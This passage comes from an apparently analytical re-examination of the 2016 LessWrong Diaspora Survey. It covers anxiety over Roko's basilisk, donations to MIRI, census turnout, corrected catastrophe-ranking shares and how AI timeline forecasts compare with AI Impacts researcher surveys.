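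Far more people thought that something like the basilisk could be dangerous. A total of 199 people (13%) attributed the danger to decision theory, alone or together with social effects. Some of them probably agreed with Yudkowsky that Roko's version fails but a better one might work. The most common concern, held by 253 people (17%), was that such thought experiments make everybody involved look foolish. A little over half saw no danger at all.

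### Anxiety

When asked whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk, 8.8% of respondents said yes and another 11.8% said yes, but only because they worry about everything. The two groups total 331 people, or 20.6%. Even a second of unease counted as a yes, so ingres also asked for the longest time people had spent worrying.

| Longest time spent worrying | Respondents | Share of the 804 who worried |
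|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | – |
| A few seconds | 237 | 29.5% |
| A minute | 298 | 37.1% |
| An hour | 176 | 21.9% |
| One to three days | 68 | 8.5% |
| A week | 12 | 1.5% |
| A month or more | 13 | 1.6% |

ingres wrote that 93.8% of those who had worried did so for no more than an hour. That figure is wrong, because it includes the 714 people who had never worried. Among the 804 who had, 711 worried for an hour or less, which is 88%. The share who worried for longer is therefore about 12%, nearly twice what ingres reported.

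The answers to the two questions about anxiety over the Basilisk don't match well. Although 79% denied ever feeling anxious, only 47% said they had spent no time worrying. At least 473 people gave a length of time without reporting any anxiety. Many probably took "worrying about the Basilisk" to mean thinking about it, which would explain why two-thirds of the 804 who gave a length of time chose a minute or less. If so, the 331 who admitted to anxiety are a better base for estimating how long it lasted, and as many as 28% of them could have worried for more than an hour. The worry passed quickly for most people, but it may have lasted longer among those who reported anxiety than the published summary suggests.

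At the time of the survey, 29 people were worried about the basilisk and another 60 were worried only because they worry about everything, for a total of 5.5%. ingres suspected that the survey section caused some of this worry by repeatedly using the words "Basilisk" and "worry".

ingres also compared anxiety about the basilisk with the psychiatric conditions people had reported. Autism raised the chance of it somewhat, while anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder raised it much more. This counts against the remark in *Slate*, though only indirectly, because the remark was about believing in the basilisk and ingres had looked at who was anxious about it.

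### Did MIRI profit from the basilisk?

Some critics accused MIRI of making money, intentionally or not, from people frightened by the basilisk. ingres was reluctant to add to the criticism of MIRI but thought the charge serious and plausible enough to check. People who called the basilisk argument correct and people who had ever worried about it were each about twice as likely as other respondents to donate to MIRI.

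The result for believers is based on very few people. If all hundred MIRI donors answered the question on correctness, about 7% of those who answered it were donors. Twice that rate among the 75 believers would be about ten people. In so small a group, chance or a few joke answers could easily account for most of the difference. The believers gave about $6,600, roughly 5% of the total, which is proportionate to their 5% share of the respondents.

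The result for people who had worried covers a larger group, and ingres considered it the strongest evidence for the charge. But their most common donation was ten dollars. Roko's imagined AI would punish people who knew of the danger and gave less than all of their disposable income, so anyone who took the threat seriously would have had little reason to expect ten dollars to protect them.

ingres's own explanation was that someone capable of worrying about the basilisk is probably worried about AI in general, and gives to MIRI for that reason. The data can't confirm this, because fear of the basilisk is itself a fear of AI and the survey had no way to separate the two. It also didn't ask which came first. Someone who already supported MIRI would have spent more time around the people who discussed the basilisk, and so had more chances to hear of it and worry. An analyst could compare donors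 and non-donors among the 271 people who ranked unfriendly AI first, but that would control for concern about AI only crudely and would leave few donors to compare.

ingres thought that the donations the basilisk had driven away, and the damage it had done to MIRI's cause, outweighed any donations that fear of it had brought in. That is plausible, given how often people on Reddit and Hacker News used the basilisk to mock LessWrong, but the survey has no figures for it. People whom the basilisk had put off both MIRI and LessWrong were unlikely to take the survey.

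## How the results compare with other surveys

The 2016 survey was the largest of at least ten that LessWrong users have run on their community since 2009. Alexander's earlier questionnaires contained many of the same questions, and comparing the answers shows that opinion on AI had changed very little by 2016. AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in the same year and got dates that were earlier or later than LessWrong's depending on how it asked the question. Expectations have changed a lot since then, and few people in these circles would now give a date like 2080.

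### Turnout

Screwtape (2024), in *2023 Survey Results*, listed the turnout of every census up to that year.

| Census | Responses | Days open |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | – |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 33 |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 23 |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 40 |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 27 |
| 2016 | 3,083 | 39 |
| 2017 | about 300 | – |
| 2020 | 61 | – |
| 2022 | 186 | – |
| 2023 | 558 | 32 |

ingres took the doubling in 2016 to mean that the community had moved and not shrunk. But if turnout measured the size of the community, it would have lost 98% of its members between 2016 and 2020 and then grown ninefold by 2023. Turnout depends heavily on how widely the organisers advertise. In 2023 Screwtape tested this by having the survey advertised in one place after another and counting the new responses over the next day or two, and they arrived in bursts. Alexander's present blog, Astral Codex Ten, has a large readership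 of its own, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* counted 5,975 respondents, more than ten times as many as the LessWrong census of 2023.

The extra days in 2016 explain little of the increase in responses. The 2014 census was receiving about ten responses a day by the end, and Alexander estimated that another thirteen days would only have brought its total up to that of 2013.

A more important reason is that the 2016 total of 3,083 responses includes people who gave up partway. The 2014 software seems to have kept only finished questionnaires, since only 13 of the 1,503 records lacked an answer on sex. The gap in responses between the two surveys narrows sharply on the later questions.

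| People who answered | 2014 | 2016 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything at all | 1,503 | 3,083 | 105% |
| Sex at birth | 1,490 | about 2,420 | 62% |
| How they used LessWrong | 1,477 | 2,058 | 39% |
| Most likely catastrophe (listed options) | 1,386 | 1,542 | 11% |
| Year of the Singularity | 1,177 | 1,233 | 5% |
| Chance of reaching 2100 | 1,394 | 1,455 | 4% |

It was reasonable for ingres to count partial responses as evidence of readership, since someone who quits the survey after ten minutes is still a reader. But those responses don't help with the AI questions, which got only slightly more answers in 2016 than in the previous survey.

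### Who the extra respondents were

Nearly all the growth in respondents between 2014 and 2016 came from people who read LessWrong without registering. Their number rose from 528 to 1,120, and their share of respondents from 35% to 54%. The number of respondents with an account fell slightly, from 949 to 938. Among them, the number who had written a post for Main, the site's front section, fell from 102 to 72.

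Between the 2014 and 2016 surveys, the share of respondents who had read all or almost all of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's core essays, fell from 28% to 23%, although their number rose from 427 to 487. The old readership was still there, but newcomers made up more of the total. The number who regularly attended meetups barely changed, from 154 to 157, and the number who spent time with other LessWrong users as part of everyday life rose from 112 to 158.

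These counts fit ingres's view that the community had moved rather than shrunk, since the people most attached to it did not disappear when the website emptied. They don't prove it, because the organisers advertised more widely in 2016 than in 2014 and so should have found more of the lapsed account-holders. Finding the same number of people could mean that there were fewer to find.

Some of the apparent newcomers had probably been around for years. In 2012 Alexander noticed that several friends closely involved with LessWrong had not heard of that year's census. One spent her time in a chat channel and another mostly went to meetups. The diaspora had begun well before anyone surveyed it, and the earlier censuses missed part of it.

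The censuses also did not survey the same people each time. In 2014 only a little over half of those who answered the question had taken an earlier census. Any change in the averages could therefore come from people changing their minds or from different people answering.

### Did more people come to fear AI?

The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports that the share choosing unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe rose from 16.2% in 2014 to 17.2% in 2016. The increase comes entirely from a change of denominator. Alexander divided the 244 people who chose AI in 2014 by all 1,503 respondents, including those who left the question blank, while ingres divided the 271 who chose it in 2016 by only the 1,577 who answered.

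Something is wrong with the published changes, because they add up to +5.7 points across the eight disasters, when gains and losses should roughly cancel out. Dividing by all responses in both years would be no better. So many people in 2016 quit before reaching the question that AI's share would appear to fall by almost half, from 16.2% to 8.8%.

A fairer comparison divides both counts by the number of people who chose one of the eight listed disasters. (Alexander didn't publish a count for "other" in 2014, so "other" has to be left out of both years.) That gives:

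2014: 244 ÷ 1,386 = 17.6%

2016: 271 ÷ 1,542 = 17.6%

The rise disappears in these percentages, which neither Alexander nor ingres published. The same division gives them for every census since 2011. The options were the same each time, and the 2012 question had exactly the same wording as the 2016 question.

| Disaster | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic (bioengineered) | 19.7% | 25.0% | 24.8% | 22.4% | 23.0% |
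| Nuclear war | 15.3% | 14.3% | 13.9% | 17.2% | 21.1% |
| Unfriendly AI | 18.3% | 14.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Environmental collapse | 14.7% | 15.7% | 16.6% | 15.7% | 16.3% |
| Economic or political collapse | 13.6% | 12.6% | 11.6% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Pandemic (natural) | 9.0% | 9.1% | 9.6% | 8.2% | 7.8% |
| Asteroid strike | 4.7% | 4.0% | 4.3% | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| Nanotech / grey goo | 4.7% | 4.5% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 1.2% |

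AI's share showed no clear trend between 2011 and 2016. It dipped in 2012, then recovered, and was slightly lower in 2016 than in 2011. AI ranked second in 2014, five votes ahead of nuclear war, and fell to third in 2016 only because nuclear war overtook it.

After the correction, the share of respondents choosing nuclear war still rises, but by 3.9 points instead of the published 4.8. That is about 2.7 times the standard error expected from random samples of this size, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. ingres wondered whether the new respondents or the geopolitical situation had caused the rise. The share had already risen by more than three points between 2013 and 2014, before anyone advertised the census to the diaspora, so new respondents can't easily account for the whole increase. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, between those two censuses, so geopolitics is the better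 guess for the earlier part.

AI's share could have stayed at 17.6% even if people with accounts had become more worried about AI, provided the unregistered readers who joined in 2016 were less worried. An analyst could test this by comparing the two groups in the public data.

The change of denominator also affected other results. ingres reported that the share of respondents who called themselves effective altruists had risen by 11 points, but warned that the 2014 percentages did not add up to 100. Among those who answered the question, the share rose by about 3.5 points, from 35.8% to 39.2%.

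### The Singularity and the chance of reaching 2100

Two of the forecasting questions go back to 2009. The figures for that year come from *Survey Results*, the write-up of the first census.

| Census | Singularity, median year | Chance of avoiding a catastrophe, mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2067 | 73.1% | 80% |
| 2011 | 2080 | 67.6% | 80% |
| 2012 | – | 71.1% | 80% |
| 2013 | 2089 | 72.9% | 80% |
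| 2014 | 2090 | 72.1% | 80% |
| 2016 | 2080 | 76.3% | 80% |

The median date respondents gave for the Singularity became 23 years later between 2009 and 2014, then ten years earlier by 2016. ingres thought it had not changed much since 2014, which is fair because the answers varied widely. In 2014, a quarter of respondents said 2060 or earlier and a quarter said 2150 or later.

The wording of the question also changed at some point. An early version asked for a year with an even chance of the Singularity on either side of it, but did not tell people to assume that it would happen. Someone who gave it a 60% chance of ever happening should have named a much later year under that wording than under the 2016 wording. Respondents also had different events in mind as early as 2009. Of the 114 people with a view that year, *Survey Results* counted 85 who preferred Yudkowsky's version of the Singularity,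 in which an AI rapidly improves itself, and 29 who preferred that of the economist Robin Hanson, who expects a broader economic acceleration.

In 2011 some people suspected that mentioning the year 2100 in the catastrophe question was pulling answers to the Singularity question towards that year. Alexander changed the order of the questions after 104 responses and found no significant difference in the answers. That is some reassurance about the 2016 data, where 2100 was again the most common answer. But he used a t-test, which compares means, and a few extremely distant years can distort the mean on this question. Unless he removed them first, the test would probably have missed a moderate effect.

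The median chance of avoiding a catastrophe was 80% in all six censuses, but the mean rose by four points between 2014 and 2016. If ingres's code discarded answers of zero, as it seems to have done elsewhere, that would have raised the 2016 mean a little. Explaining the whole rise would take about 84 missing zeros, though, and it is hard to believe that so many people answered zero. The newcomers may have been more optimistic.

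### Opinions of MIRI

The 2014 census asked people to rate MIRI from 1 to 5. Agreement with its mission averaged 3.9, and belief in its effectiveness averaged 3.2. For 2016, ingres's results on the future and charity contain no such ratings and list MIRI only as a recipient of donations, so they don't show whether the community's opinion of MIRI had changed.

Donations are a poor measure of how support changed between the surveys. The average reported donation was $512 to MIRI and CFAR combined in 2014 and $1,418 to MIRI alone in 2016, but only the 2014 average includes the many respondents who gave nothing. Total reported donations to the two organisations fell from about $517,000 in 2014 to about $269,000 in 2016, but a few large donors skipping the 2016 survey could account for much of the difference. The spread of the 2014 answers implies that one person reported giving at least $60,000.

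### Machine learning researchers in 2016

AI Impacts found respondents more systematically than ingres did. According to its *FAQ*, it invited researchers who had published at two venues, which it expanded to six in 2023. Unlike ingres, it knew whom it had asked and could work out how many refused. The researchers could still decline, though, and people who are expert at building AI systems are not necessarily good at forecasting them.

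AI Impacts also gave the researchers a definition of high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told them to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The median researcher gave it a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years, a 50% chance within 40 years (by about 2056), and a 90% chance within a century.

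Other researchers were asked about jobs instead of tasks and gave much later dates. They first estimated when machines would be able to do several particular jobs, such as driving a truck or performing surgery, and then when machines would be able to do every existing job. Their median forecast gave an even chance of that in 90 years, or by about 2106. Logically, the jobs can't take longer than the tasks, because a machine that can do every task can also do every job. Researchers also gave later forecasts when asked for the probability of an event by a given year than when asked for the year by which it would reach a given probability. Those who gave years put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence at 40 years, but those who gave probabilities put the chance of it within 40 years at only 30%.

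LessWrong's median of 2080 falls between the researchers' dates of 2056 and 2106, so it doesn't show that LessWrong respondents expected earlier or later dates than researchers did. The LessWrong respondents were also forecasting a different event. The closest match in the researchers' survey is a question about whether technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, once high-level machine intelligence existed. The median answers were a 20% chance within two years and an 80% chance within thirty. Adding those intervals to 2056 gives a range of 2058 to 2086 for the speed-up. Adding medians is crude, but the result suggests that the two groups may have disagreed less than their headline dates imply.

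The median researcher gave a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. This probability can't be compared with LessWrong's 17%, which is a share of respondents. The researchers' question also had no deadline, and they had to assume that the machines would exist. Nearly half of the researchers wanted the field to do more work on AI safety, and 11% thought it was already too high a priority.

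### How forecasts have changed since

Researchers' expectations had barely changed when AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022. *2022 AI expert survey results* gave 2059 as the combined forecast for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, compared with 2061 in 2016. The median chance researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was again 5%. The wording of the question still affected the forecasts. Researchers asked for dates gave a combined forecast of 29 years, while those asked for probabilities gave one of 46 years.

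The large shift came in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast was 2047, more than a decade earlier than the 2022 forecast. Some of the change could come from inviting people from six venues instead of two, but language models had also improved a great deal since 2022.

Expectations on LessWrong moved even further. In an informal poll on the site in the mid-2020s, the median year for the Singularity was 2040, forty years earlier than in the 2016 survey. A similar poll on the EA Forum gave 2038 or 2039. Both polls were small and self-selected, and the EA Forum's question on the probability of a catastrophe received only twelve responses. The exact years are therefore unreliable, but a forty-year difference is harder to explain by who chose to answer.

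People who work on AI risk expect artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people in all areas) even sooner. In February 2026, before a summit of leaders in the field, 59 attendees gave a median estimate of 2033 for when the chance of its arrival would reach 50%. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future before 2100 was 25%. The 2016 respondents' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was almost the same, at 24%, but the summit figure also includes futures in which AI takes power and most people survive.
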